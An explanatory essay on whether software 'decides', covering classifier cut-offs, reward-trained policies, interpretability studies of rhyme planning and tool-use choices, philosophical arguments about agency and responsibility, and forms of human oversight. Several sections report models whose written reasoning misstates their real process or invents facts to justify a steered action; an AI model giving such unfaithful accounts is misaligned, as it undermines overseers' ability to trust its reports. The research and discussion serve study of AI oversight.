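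Some systems have no single cut-off. *FraudFox* (2026) describes software that accepts an online order or sends it for investigation, whichever has the higher expected profit. The choice depends on both the probability of fraud and the price, so the software can send an order for a television to investigators but accept an order for a paperback with the same probability of fraud.

### Cut-offs that nobody chose

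A classifier has a cut-off even if its programmers never think about one. Two-way classifiers in scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, switch at a probability of 50% by default, according to the documentation page *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*. This makes sense if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, but in lending they rarely are. In the example with *g* = £200, a 50% cut-off would approve loans on which the lender expects to lose £800.

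The library can also search for a better cut-off by itself. Its worked example uses records of 1,000 German loan applicants, 300 of them bad risks, and treats approving a bad risk as five times as costly as refusing a good one. The program tried many cut-offs and selected 2%, which reduced the total cost of mistakes on a separate set of applicants from 232 units to 134. It selected 28% when it tuned the cut-off on the same cases it had been trained on, a practice that scikit-learn's documentation warns about. An applicant with an estimated risk of 10% would get a loan with the 28% cut-off but not with the 2% cut-off. In both cases, people chose only the five-to-one ratio and the search method.

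Engineers can also set a cut-off through the training data. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved that changing the mix of past cases can have the same effect as moving the cut-off. To make a classifier with a 50% cut-off behave as if its cut-off were 10%, engineers keep all the defaults in the data but only one in nine of the repaid loans (0.1/0.9). The odds of default in the data are then nine times higher, so an applicant whose real probability of default is 10% gets a score of 50%. Somebody chose the 10% cut-off, but that figure appears nowhere in the finished software.

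Elkan advised against changing the training data to account for costs, because it makes little difference to some standard learning methods. He recommended learning the probabilities from the data as they are, then using the costs to work out the decision. This also makes it easier to establish who decided what, because an auditor can still find the costs and the cut-off.

Moor concluded that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are. Johnson (2025) replied in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* that this is impossible because values are intertwined with how computers make decisions. The German example partly supports Johnson. The five-to-one ratio is a judgement about how bad it is to turn away someone who would have repaid, and it counts only the lender's losses. A person made that judgement, and the software applied it to people whose cases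 that person had never considered. But the software did not decide what the values should be, which is what Moor wanted to forbid.

### Learning from a reward alone

In the loan example, the prediction is separate from the cut-off. But engineers can also train a policy end to end, so that the system maps its observations directly to actions and people set only the reward.

Suppose a shop earns £1 on each sandwich it sells and loses £3 on each one it throws away. If *q* is the chance of selling one more sandwich, ordering it is profitable on average when *q* − 3(1 − *q*) is positive, or *q* is above 75%. Engineers could write this calculation into the ordering software, or they could reward a learned system with the day's profit and let it try different orders over thousands of simulated days. If the training works, the system will order roughly as if it applied the 75% rule, but it may never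 calculate a probability of sale, and no line of code will contain the figure. A planner who wants fewer empty shelves would have to change the reward and retrain the system instead of adjusting a number.

The people who chose the reward made a very powerful rule-setting decision, but they didn't choose the policy. Two rewards that look equally sensible can produce different orders on a given day, and the engineers may not know those orders in advance. More of the deciding, in Moor's broad sense, happens in the learned system than in the credit score case.

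### Drawing an action from probabilities

According to the forum post *Anticipation in LLMs*, a language model estimates the probability of each possible next word, and the software draws one using those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Suppose an agent is replying to a supplier's offer, and the model gives "accept" a probability of 0.7 and "decline" 0.3. In ten runs on the same offer, the agent would accept about seven times.

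The draw is a selection in Moor's narrow sense, like tossing a biased coin. Any weighing must happen earlier, in the computation that produced a probability of 0.7 rather than 0.2. Shepherd similarly argues that deliberation requires more than the ability to recall ideas and combine them. A mind that did this at random would only be wandering. Developers can remove chance by having the software always take the most probable word, but this does not change how the model computes the probabilities.

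A single draw rarely settles an action, because a command such as a payment takes many tokens (words or fragments of words), and the surrounding software acts only once the command is complete. Many current models also write pages of reasoning before the command. Researchers have tested whether that reasoning records the model's weighing of options and whether the model commits only when it writes the command. They did this by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text.

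### Planning ahead in verse

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. Its researchers found patterns of activity representing possible rhyme words at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Researchers call these patterns features, and they correspond to recognisable ideas, such as the word "rabbit". A model that produces one token at a time could instead have written the second line without a plan and looked for a rhyme only at the end.

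The researchers then changed the features to test whether they affected what the model wrote. When they suppressed "rabbit" in one poem, the model ended its line with "habit" and adjusted the words leading up to it. They also took 25 randomly chosen poems and artificially activated the feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the planning point. The model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time, often restructuring the whole line to fit it. For example, after a first line about the light of the silver moon, the original second line ended with a peaceful night, but with "green" inserted, the new line described a meadow.

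This looks like a small commitment that guides later steps. It is also close to the kind of state that the weaker version of Mele's account requires, since something inside the system settles how the line will end before the words appear. But choosing a rhyme is very different from making a payment, and the inserted plan failed in 30% of the cases, so the commitment was not binding.

Later studies disagree about how common such planning is. *What’s the plan?* (2026) reports that interventions at the end of the preceding line could change the rhyme, and the words leading to it, in a range of models. *Where’s the Plan?* found that the upcoming rhyme could be read at the line break in all three model families it examined, and more clearly in larger models, but only one model, Gemma-3-27B, used that information. The others kept using the original rhyme word throughout the line, and intervening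 at the line break had almost no effect on them.

The methods may explain part of the difference. A strong enough intervention at the line break can change a model's output even if the model doesn't normally use that point for planning. The result for Gemma is more specific, because *Where's the Plan?* traced the transfer of information to five small components that together account for about 90% of the effect. At least some models therefore plan a rhyme ahead, but being able to read the rhyme from a model's internal state is not enough to show that the model is planning.

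### Choices that come before the written reasoning

For an agent, a more relevant choice is whether to use a tool. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied this choice in two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They used two collections of requests, When2Call and BFCL, in which a model only sometimes has a suitable tool.

They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts whether the model will end up using a tool. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher value to a randomly chosen case where the model used a tool than to one where it did not. Random guessing would score 50%. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probe scored over 90% for both models on both collections, and over 95% in three of the four combinations. The score fell early in the reasoning and then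 rose to nearly 100% by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time.

A probe tests only whether information is present in a model, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains, so it cannot show that the model uses that information. In many of these requests, the answer may also have been obvious from the start. For example, if a user wants a song and the only tool sets the volume, a person could predict the right action from the request alone.

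Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore also intervened. They averaged the activations from cases where the model used a tool, subtracted the average from cases where it did not, and called the difference **v**. During new runs they changed each activation **h** to **h** + α**v**, with a positive α to push the model towards using a tool and a negative α to push it away. They tried 100 fresh cases in each direction. At the strongest settings, the model's action changed in the following share of cases:

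| Model | Requests | From using a tool to not using one | From not using a tool to using one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A push of similar size in an unrelated direction never changed the action, so the identified direction does influence what the model does. In several rows, however, pushing along it left most of the choices unchanged.

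The written reasoning often changed to fit the new action. In the song example, where a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", the model correctly reasoned without the push that it could not play music. With the push, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other language models classify such changes. On When2Call, these two judges agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which the push made Qwen3-4B use a tool. In 53 of them, the reasoning contained invented facts, default values or user wishes. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds.

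These results do not quite show that the models choose first and reason afterwards. Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated the push from activations before the reasoning, but they kept applying it while the model wrote. The push could have distorted the reasoning at every step, and the distorted reasoning could have led to the new action. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to apply the push only once, before the reasoning starts.

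*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) suggests that whether a model reaches its answer before it writes out its reasoning depends on how developers trained it. In models trained mainly to follow instructions, researchers could often read the final answer, and change it, before the written reasoning began. In GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, the early signal of the answer was considerably weaker on every set of questions but one, and even on that set, altering the signal hardly ever changed the answer. The paper's explanation is that such a model works out most of its answer in the text. Esakkiraja and colleagues did find a strong early signal in GPT-OSS 20B for the choice of whether to use a tool, but they did not test whether altering it had any effect. *ChainSearch* (2026), which used an artificial search task, found that a probe became better at predicting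 whether a model would reach the right answer as the reasoning went on, as one would expect if the reasoning helped produce the answer.

In experiments by the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, people flexed a wrist whenever they liked. Their brain activity began to build up about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but they reported becoming aware of their intention only about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet concluded that the brain had decided when the build-up began. Mele argues that there is no good reason to place the decision that early, and some evidence that it comes much later. A signal that predicts a choice may be only a leaning, and this could also be true of the early signal in a language model, particularly since the probe's final prediction differed from its first in up to a fifth of cases.

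### Stated reasons and real causes

A model's explanation of its choice can be wrong even when nobody has interfered with the model. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One group of features inside the model estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. The model had learned from human text how people explain addition, and had learned separately how to add.

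Esakkiraja and colleagues also draw on a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which showed that hidden cues in a question can influence a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. A later study of reasoning models found that their written reasoning reflected the real process only selectively. Written reasoning still has some value as evidence, but a reviewer who reads an agent's reasons for refusing a claim cannot assume that different facts would have changed the outcome. A better test is to change the facts and run the agent again.

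### Degrees of deciding

Describing how far a system decides is more useful than answering yes or no. Moor's narrow sense requires selection, meaning the system's output picks one option over another. The broad sense adds weighing, in which the system evaluates evidence about the case or compares the options' likely consequences. A third element, commitment, comes from Gold and Shadlen. In an organisation, it means that the outcome takes effect without a person making a further choice. Finally, someone or something must set the trade-off between different kinds of mistake, as the lender did by fixing the price of a loan.

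| Example | Selection | Weighing | Commitment | Who or what sets the trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, on or off | Almost none; it compares one reading with one number | Yes | The occupant |
| Defibrillator | Yes, shock or no shock | Some; it analyses the heart rhythm | Yes if fully automatic; otherwise the bystander must press the button | The makers |
| Credit-scoring model | Only together with a cut-off | It weighs evidence about the applicant, but compares no options | Yes if software applies the cut-off; no if a loan officer does | Managers, or a tuning program that uses costs they supplied |
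| Stock-ordering system | Yes, among many quantities | Yes, though in a system trained on rewards it may be hard to find | Yes, except for unusual orders | Managers, through targets or a reward |
| Purchasing agent | Yes, among items it has found | Yes, judging by what it does; its written reasons may not match the process | Not while the user approves each purchase | Partly the user's instructions, partly the model's training |

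A system's ability to commit to an action need not depend on how much it weighs the options. A thermostat turns on the heating with almost no weighing, while a purchasing agent may compare 40 kettles and still be unable to buy one.

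## The argument that only people decide

Software can select an option, weigh evidence and commit to an outcome, yet many philosophers and computer scientists deny that it ever decides anything. Their arguments mostly share one form:

1. Deciding requires some feature F.
2. AI systems lack F.
3. So AI systems do not decide, and what looks like a machine's decision is really a decision by the people who built or used it.

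They disagree about what F is. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, lists most of the candidates. According to Rehak, an agent needs its own intention, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility.

The conclusion makes two claims, that the machine did not decide and that a person did. The first follows if the machine lacks F, but the second does not. In the earlier example, a higher interest rate got an applicant a loan although nobody at the lender had considered that applicant. A defender of the argument can say that people decided the case in advance by adopting a general rule. The defender can instead accept that some loans go through without anyone deciding on them, but that means giving up the second claim.

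### Consciousness

Moor rejected consciousness as a requirement for making decisions because people make many decisions without being aware of them. A driver in heavy traffic can make complex decisions while thinking about something else. People also choose food and clothes without knowing what influenced them, and companies spend a lot on market research to find out.

This reply defeats the claim that every decision must be conscious, but not the weaker claim that only a being that is sometimes conscious can decide. The distracted driver in Moor's example could start paying attention at any moment, and cares about getting home alive. But if awareness played no part in the driver's change of lane, defenders of the weaker claim have to explain why awareness at other times should matter.

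The argument that only people decide is strongest for moral decisions. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* argues that people know torture is wrong partly because they have felt pain, so a computer's knowledge of the same fact would be superficial. That may be a good reason to keep software away from criminal sentencing, but it has little bearing on how much milk a shop should order. The essay also refers to "decisions made by computers", so it accepts that computers decide, though it considers their decisions fundamentally different from human ones.

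Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness in a machine, so anyone who chooses consciousness as F has trouble establishing the second premise as well as the first.

### Goals of one's own

A second candidate is having goals that nobody else supplied. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, gives the example of software that monitors a user's mental health. When the information is ambiguous, the software may overestimate the risk of self-harm as a precaution. This makes sense only if the overall aim is to get people to seek help, and the designers chose that aim. The software can form sub-goals, but they serve the aim that people gave it. By contrast, no designer gave animals their goals of survival and reproduction.

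One objection is that employees also pursue other people's goals. A loan officer who applies the bank's lending policy is working towards the bank's profit and still decides whether to grant a loan. Popa could reply that human adults can set goals for themselves, and that the officer presumably took the job for personal reasons. That is a difference between the officer and the software, but it concerns the officer's life as a whole. When assessing a loan application, both work towards a goal that somebody else chose.

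A learned system may also do things that nobody wanted. Popa discusses a robot toy that learns to run around a flat and injures a child. Its makers wanted it to be both entertaining and safe, so Popa treats the injury as a failure to meet human goals and expects the makers to fix the design. This is a sensible way to judge the robot, but it does less to explain its behaviour, because the makers' wish for a safe toy did not cause the injury.

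Some followers of Wittgenstein object that Popa concedes too much to machines. They would compare software to a butterfly's colouring, which seems to have the purpose of fooling predators although causes explain it completely. Popa replies that the link between a hammer's shape and its use is obvious, but the chain of causes inside a learned system is too long and obscure to follow, so people need to refer to goals to explain what it does.

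Popa concludes that AI systems cannot bear moral responsibility, because people set the goals. Popa does not conclude that machines never decide. The paper describes the software as making a decision and grants such systems "minimal agency".

### Creating a reason

Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, propose a feature that matters when the reasons on each side are equal. They take it from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who imagines someone with equally strong reasons to become a philosopher or a trapeze artist. This person could toss a coin or go over the reasons again. Chang adds that they could also commit to some consideration, such as a secret love of sequins, and so make it a reason that counts. She calls this a voluntarist reason because an act of will creates it.

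Swanepoel and Corks compare this with how an ensemble breaks ties. An ensemble is a group of separately trained neural networks that vote on each case. With two options, an odd number of networks prevents a tie, but with three options, eleven networks can split five, five and one, so designers add a further step. The software may pick the option that appeared more often in the training data, average the networks' confidence, or look for the most similar past example. If there is still a tie, it may follow the network with the lowest index number or draw one at random. None of these methods creates a reason, whereas a human manager with two equally good job applicants may settle on one applicant's membership of a debating club as the reason to hire that person.

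People who pick at random are a problem for the view that deciding requires the ability to create a reason. An airline passenger who has no preference between chicken and fish and just says "chicken" has decided what to eat. Chang accepts random picking for choices as small as this. Swanepoel and Corks could reply that the passenger was able to create a reason and didn't bother. But if the passenger didn't use the ability, it is unclear why having it should make the choice a decision. Most cases also involve no tie. If a lender's cut-off is 10% and an applicant's risk is 30%, nobody needs to create a reason for refusing.

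The two authors offer tie-breaking as one of several hallmarks of agency, which is a weaker claim than the first premise. Their evidence about AI comes only from classifiers. A language-model agent with two equal applicants might well write that it chose one because of their debating experience. That sentence would prove little, because in the experiments on tool use, models that researchers pushed towards an action often invented facts to justify it. But the manager's reason is open to a similar doubt, since the manager may have preferred the first applicant before thinking of the debating club.

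### Real alternatives

A choice seems to require that the chooser could have done something else. Rehak argues that AI systems are deterministic: the same input and internal state always produce the same output. When a chatbot's answers vary, it is because its developers deliberately built in randomness. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, agrees that drawing words at random is not choosing them, but does not think a free action must be undetermined. Keshet considers an action free if the agent performs it for reasons and regards it as its own.

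Determinism is a risky thing to hold against machines, because human brains may be deterministic too. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, avoids the problem by setting three conditions that apply equally to people and machines:

- **Intentional agency:** the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it has different courses of action to choose from.
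- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

Although the second condition seems to exclude any deterministic program, List holds that such a program can meet it, because what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose a purchasing agent wants a kettle for under £40 and has found suitable ones at two shops. A vast number of exact machine states fit that description, some leading to an order from the first shop and others to an order from the second. Only one order is possible given the exact state, but both are possible given only the agent's goal and information. List argues that the condition concerns what is possible given the goal and information. Political scientists likewise assume that voters have a choice when they explain how people vote, without describing the exact state of anyone's brain.

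In the 2024 draft of the paper, List applies two tests for causal control: the agent would not have performed the action without the intention, and it would still have performed it with the intention in similar circumstances. A purchasing agent passes if it orders a kettle only when it has the goal of getting one, and still orders one after the shop redesigns its website.

A chess computer also compares its options and picks the best, so these conditions may look too easy to meet. In reply, the draft limited free will to systems that nobody can explain without treating them as choosers. A chess computer fails this test because a rule that gives one move for each position explains it just as well. The weaker 2025 version requires only "good explanatory reasons" to treat the system as a chooser. With unlimited time, an engineer could explain a stock-ordering system calculation by calculation,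 but planners have good reason to explain it by its targets.

List sets out criteria but does not settle whether any current system meets them. *Artificial intelligence and free will* (Martela, 2025) applies them to Voyager, a language-model agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and to Spitenik, an invented assassin drone. Martela concludes that both have "functional" free will, because the only viable way to explain their behaviour is to assume that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. Martela does not claim that they are conscious. List dislikes the word "functional" because it may suggest a lesser form of free will.

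Critics worry about what companies might do with such conclusions. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that List confuses the ability to function autonomously with the kind of free will that makes someone responsible, and that this confusion helps people evade responsibility. List's draft does separate the two, stating that responsibility also requires the capacity for moral thought, which animals arguably lack. But the worry is reasonable, because public summaries can blur the distinction. Aalto University's press release about Martela's study, *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, says that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent, and only later quotes Martela's qualification that free will is not enough for moral responsibility.

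### Answerability

The last candidate is accountability for the outcome. IBM's 1979 rule about unaccountable computers concerns who should make decisions, though people often quote it as evidence that computers don't make them. The rule is a prohibition, and there would be no point in prohibiting something computers could not do.

Moor took a similar position in the same year. He thought computers were causally, but not legally or morally, responsible for their decisions, and remarked, "One cannot sue a computer." He concluded that people have a continuing duty to ask how competent a computer is and why it should decide instead of a person. He feared that economic incentives would discourage them from asking.

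Keshet argues that a responsible agent takes its actions as its own and can justify or disown them, which software cannot do. Keshet compares a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard with a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature. The person is mistaken, but the thermometer has only malfunctioned, because its reading has meaning only for the people who use it. Keshet says the same of language models, which learn statistical patterns in text, and concludes that responsibility stays with their designers, deployers, users and institutions.

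Keshet's account of training is incomplete because it describes only models that learn to predict the next word of existing text and never learn from text they have generated. Developers now also train language models by rewarding some of their output, such as a program that runs correctly. This connects a model's output to something besides other text, which weakens the argument that its internal states cannot be about anything. It does not show that a model's actions can be its own or that it can be held responsible for them.

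Even if Keshet is right about responsibility, deciding does not seem to require it. A four-year-old who picks the red cup has decided, although nobody would hold the child responsible for it. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) distinguishes the two, arguing that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, a decision by a non-human can be unjust even if human experts agree that it is correct, because human dignity requires a moral agent to own the decision. If this is right, a court that let software sentence people would be wrong because the software had made the decision.

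### People who use computers to decide

Another objection, which doesn't depend on any feature F, is that people make the decisions and merely use computers to do so. Moor replied by distinguishing the power to make decisions from the ability to make them. Someone has the power if they are in the right position and have the authority. Only one person at a time has the power to make US presidential decisions, although many people may have the ability. That power comes from an election under the Constitution. Americans use the president to make decisions, but the president still makes them. Moor argued that people can likewise delegate decisions to computers, and that using computers for this does not show that the computers aren't deciding.

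Software can have either the power or the ability without the other. A credit-scoring model might predict defaults better than any loan officer, and so have much of the ability, but it has no power if it only displays its score. If a bank connected a random-number generator to its approval system, the generator would have the power but no ability.

Moor thought people should judge a computer's ability by evidence. If the standards are clear, as in picking the winner of a horse race, a good record is enough. If experts disagree about the right answer, the computer's reasons matter more. His example was MYCIN, a program with over 200 rules that recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could explain its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

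The comparison with a president has limits, because a president accepts the office, can resign and can be called to account. The ethicist Deborah Johnson and her colleague Merel Noorman prefer to compare software to someone who acts for a client. Tollon explains in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* that a person who wanted to buy shares once had to phone a stockbroker, whereas trading software now buys them within limits that the client sets. Johnson and Noorman stress that this is only an analogy, because the designers' intentions determine what the software can do. Yet a client who gives a broker discretion has not chosen every share the broker buys. That is enough to support Moor's reply, which is meant to show that something can decide even while someone else is using it.

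Johnson has long denied that computers are moral agents. In *Computer systems*, she argued that they meet four of the five traditional conditions but lack "intendings to act", which arise from an agent's freedom. She does not deny that they make decisions. In a short essay in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), she wrote that some AI systems can make decisions that humans can't, such as detecting tumours invisible to the human eye. She concluded that people should adopt mechanisms to keep these systems under human control.

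Popa's objection in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, that nobody can keep values out of computer decisions, also bears on how much people hand over when they delegate. In her example of mental-health software, the designers may agree that it should protect users without ever discussing how many false alarms are worth one detected crisis. The finished software will still strike some balance between the two. Moor's distinction survives this criticism, but people who delegate power can also hand over value judgements that they never meant to give away.

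### What "the algorithm decided" hides

Rehak also objects to describing AI systems as independent agents, because this "only diverts from the actually responsible organizations", meaning the companies and authorities that program, buy and deploy the systems. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) discusses a similar warning from Helen Nissenbaum about computers as scapegoats. Once people have found one explanation for an error, they tend to underestimate the part that humans played. A computer is an especially convenient explanation when it has taken over the job of someone they would otherwise have blamed.

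Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call one form of this "agency laundering". People launder their agency when they have a technology take some action and then use it to obscure their own responsibility, so that others do not ask them to account for it. An insurance manager who wanted to pay fewer claims would be laundering that decision if he bought software that refuses many of them and then told patients that an objective system had assessed their cases. Automation alone is not laundering, since an insurer that used the same software but published its criteria and named the person in charge would not be hiding its responsibility.

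Moor warned that people who deny that computers make decisions will underestimate how much computers could affect society, because "To delegate decision making power is to delegate control." For example, bank managers who insist that they decide every loan may never find out how many applications nobody read.

Moor and Rehak disagree less than they seem to. Moor also thought that "the computer says so" should not be accepted as a reason unless someone had rigorously tested the computer's competence. Rehak goes too far in claiming that AI systems have no internal representation of a situation, since some language models represent a rhyming word before they write the line that ends with it. But the point about organisations does not depend on that claim.

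A bank can avoid both mistakes by describing the software's part and its own. It could write: "Our software refused your application because it estimated your risk of default at 12%. Our credit committee set the limit at 10%. No employee read your application." The applicant then knows whom to challenge about the limit and that nobody has considered the case individually.

### Facts, words and responsibility

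Two people can find out what kind of dispute they are having by imagining that they know everything about how a system works and what everyone involved did. If they would then agree, their dispute is about facts. If they would agree only after explaining what they each mean by "decide", it is about words. If they would still disagree about who should apologise, pay compensation or change the system, it is about responsibility.

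| Dispute | Mainly about | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does a model represent its options before it acts? | Facts | Experiments that alter its internal states |
| Did anyone at the bank look at this application? | Facts | The bank's records |
| Does "the algorithm decided" make people blame the company less? | Facts | Experiments on how people react to different wordings |
| Is a selection without consciousness a decision? | Words, once both sides agree that the system is not conscious | Saying which sense of "decide" is meant |
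| Does a deterministic program have real alternatives? | Words, and a wider dispute about human free will | Saying whether "possible" refers to the exact machine state or to the system's goals and information |
| Who must answer for a wrong refusal? | Responsibility | Law, contracts and moral argument |
| Should software ever sentence a criminal? | Responsibility and values | Moral and political argument |

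Some common arguments wrongly infer who is responsible for a decision from who made it, or the reverse. A manager who delegates a decision can still be responsible for delegating it badly, so a company cannot conclude that its staff are blameless just because its software decided. Responsibility for an outcome also does not show that anyone considered the case, so even if software cannot be responsible, it does not follow that the staff made the decision. Courts face a version of this problem when they have to work out whose state of mind counts in a contract that software concluded.

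## Human oversight and whether reviewers really judge

A bank that tells an applicant "No employee read your application" has ruled out one kind of human oversight, but it may still have others. Human oversight means a person's ability and opportunity to understand, check, change or stop what a system does. People can exercise it at five different times:

1. In design, engineers choose the data or the reward, test the system and decide whether to release it.
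2. In setting limits, managers or users choose cut-offs, budgets and the kinds of case the system may handle.
3. Before each case takes effect, a reviewer looks at it and can change the outcome.
4. During operation, someone watches the system as a whole and can stop it.
5. Afterwards, auditors check past cases, or the people affected appeal.

| Example | Design | Limits | Before each case | During operation | Afterwards |
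|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Makers test it | Occupant picks the temperature | Nobody | Occupant can switch it off | Occupant notices a cold room or a high bill |
| Defibrillator | Makers choose which rhythms call for a shock | Fixed by the design | Bystander on semi-automatic models, nobody on fully automatic ones | Bystander has a few seconds at most | Doctors can study the recorded rhythm |
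| Credit-scoring model | Developers choose the data | Managers choose the cut-off | Loan officer, for borderline cases | Managers can suspend it | Applicants complain, auditors check |
| Stock-ordering system | Engineers choose the data or reward | Planners set targets and order limits | Planner, for unusual orders | Planners can stop it | Planners compare orders with sales and waste |
| Purchasing agent | Provider trains and tests it | User or provider restricts what it may buy | User approves each purchase | User can halt it | User returns the goods |

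All five examples have some human oversight, but nobody reviews each case in advance for the thermostat, the fully automatic defibrillator, most loans or most stock orders. The claim that AI decides "without human oversight" is often true if it means that nobody reviews each case, but almost never if it means that all five kinds of oversight are absent.

How much a missing review matters depends partly on whether anyone can undo the result. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, point out that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorised it. A planner who finds too much milk on the shelves can order less tomorrow, but nobody can take back an electric shock, so most of the oversight of a defibrillator has to happen during its design.

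Users can also move their oversight earlier. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents, language-model agents that write and run software. The developers restricted the agent before giving it a task, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. Reviewing code they hadn't written was difficult, and some developers took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct.

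### Loops and levels

Companies and regulators often describe oversight in terms of a loop. A human "in the loop" takes part in the system's operation, for example by approving each outcome. A human "on the loop" can step in but doesn't have to, and a human "out of the loop" neither takes part nor can step in. These labels roughly cover the third and fourth times when oversight can happen, but not the others.

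Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace the image of the loop to diagrams of remotely operated machines, in which information flows from sensors to a person and instructions flow back to the machine. They argue that a decision system has no such return path. "Out of the loop" also has an older psychological sense, describing people who have lost track of what an automated system is doing, which can happen even to someone whose formal role is in the loop.

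In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a more precise scheme. It separates four functions that can each be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. On their ten-level scale for decisions and actions, the computer offers no help at level 1. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person. A system that shows a loan officer a credit score automates almost all of the analysis but leaves the decision to the officer.

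*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the role of the user. The last column applies them to buying a kettle.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Buying a kettle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, asking for help when needed | The user visits the shops' websites and asks the agent to summarise reviews |
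| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work and can take over at any time | The agent compares prices while the user reads reviews |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and direction while the agent leads | The agent asks whether noise matters, then searches |
| 4 | Approver | Responds only when the agent is stuck or needs permission | The agent fills the basket and asks to pay |
| 5 | Observer | Can watch, and can use an emergency off-switch | The agent buys a kettle and logs the purchase |

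They separate autonomy, the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user, from agency, its capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. An agent that can browse the web, edit files and run code, but asks its user before every step, has more agency and less autonomy. Developers can therefore give a very capable agent little autonomy. The distinction also avoids an odd result of Dung's measure, under which adding a supervisor makes a machine less of an agent.

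Safin and Balta object that organisations in regulated fields cannot choose an agent's autonomy and its power separately, because the fewer chances people have to correct an agent, the less power it is safe to give it. For example, they consider it workable for an agent to continuously scan new legislation and post briefings by itself while a supervisor reads the output and watches for exceptions, because the agent cannot alter any official record. This is a good reason to avoid some combinations, but autonomy and power are still different properties.

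### What an approval adds

At level 4, a person may contribute only a yes or a no. That answer supplies commitment, since nothing happens without it, but the person can give it without weighing anything. A thermostat does more weighing than someone who approves everything, because it compares a reading with a set number.

One test of whether an approver has judged a case is whether they would have answered differently if the recommendation had been wrong. If a loan officer would have approved the application whatever was in the file, the software alone chose between applicants, even though the loan needed the officer's click.

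*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which exhaustion can undermine) and the motivation to do the job properly. A loan officer who can overrule the software but sees only a score meets the first condition but not the second. The legal idea of meaningful human involvement similarly requires authority, competence and information.

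Researchers can test reviewers by planting wrong recommendations and counting how many they catch.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested for it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to read 50 breast X-rays. Each image came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, and the radiologists believed an AI system had made the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

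| Radiologists | Images rated correctly after a right suggestion | After a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists received a suggestion for every image, so the gap combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. It does not show how well they would have done alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured reactions to supposed AI advice, not to a product in use.

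In a 2026 pilot study of a commercial AI tool, ten readers interpreted the same mammography cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. In 14 cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. In another 14 cases where the AI raised a false alarm, their specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared) rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it.

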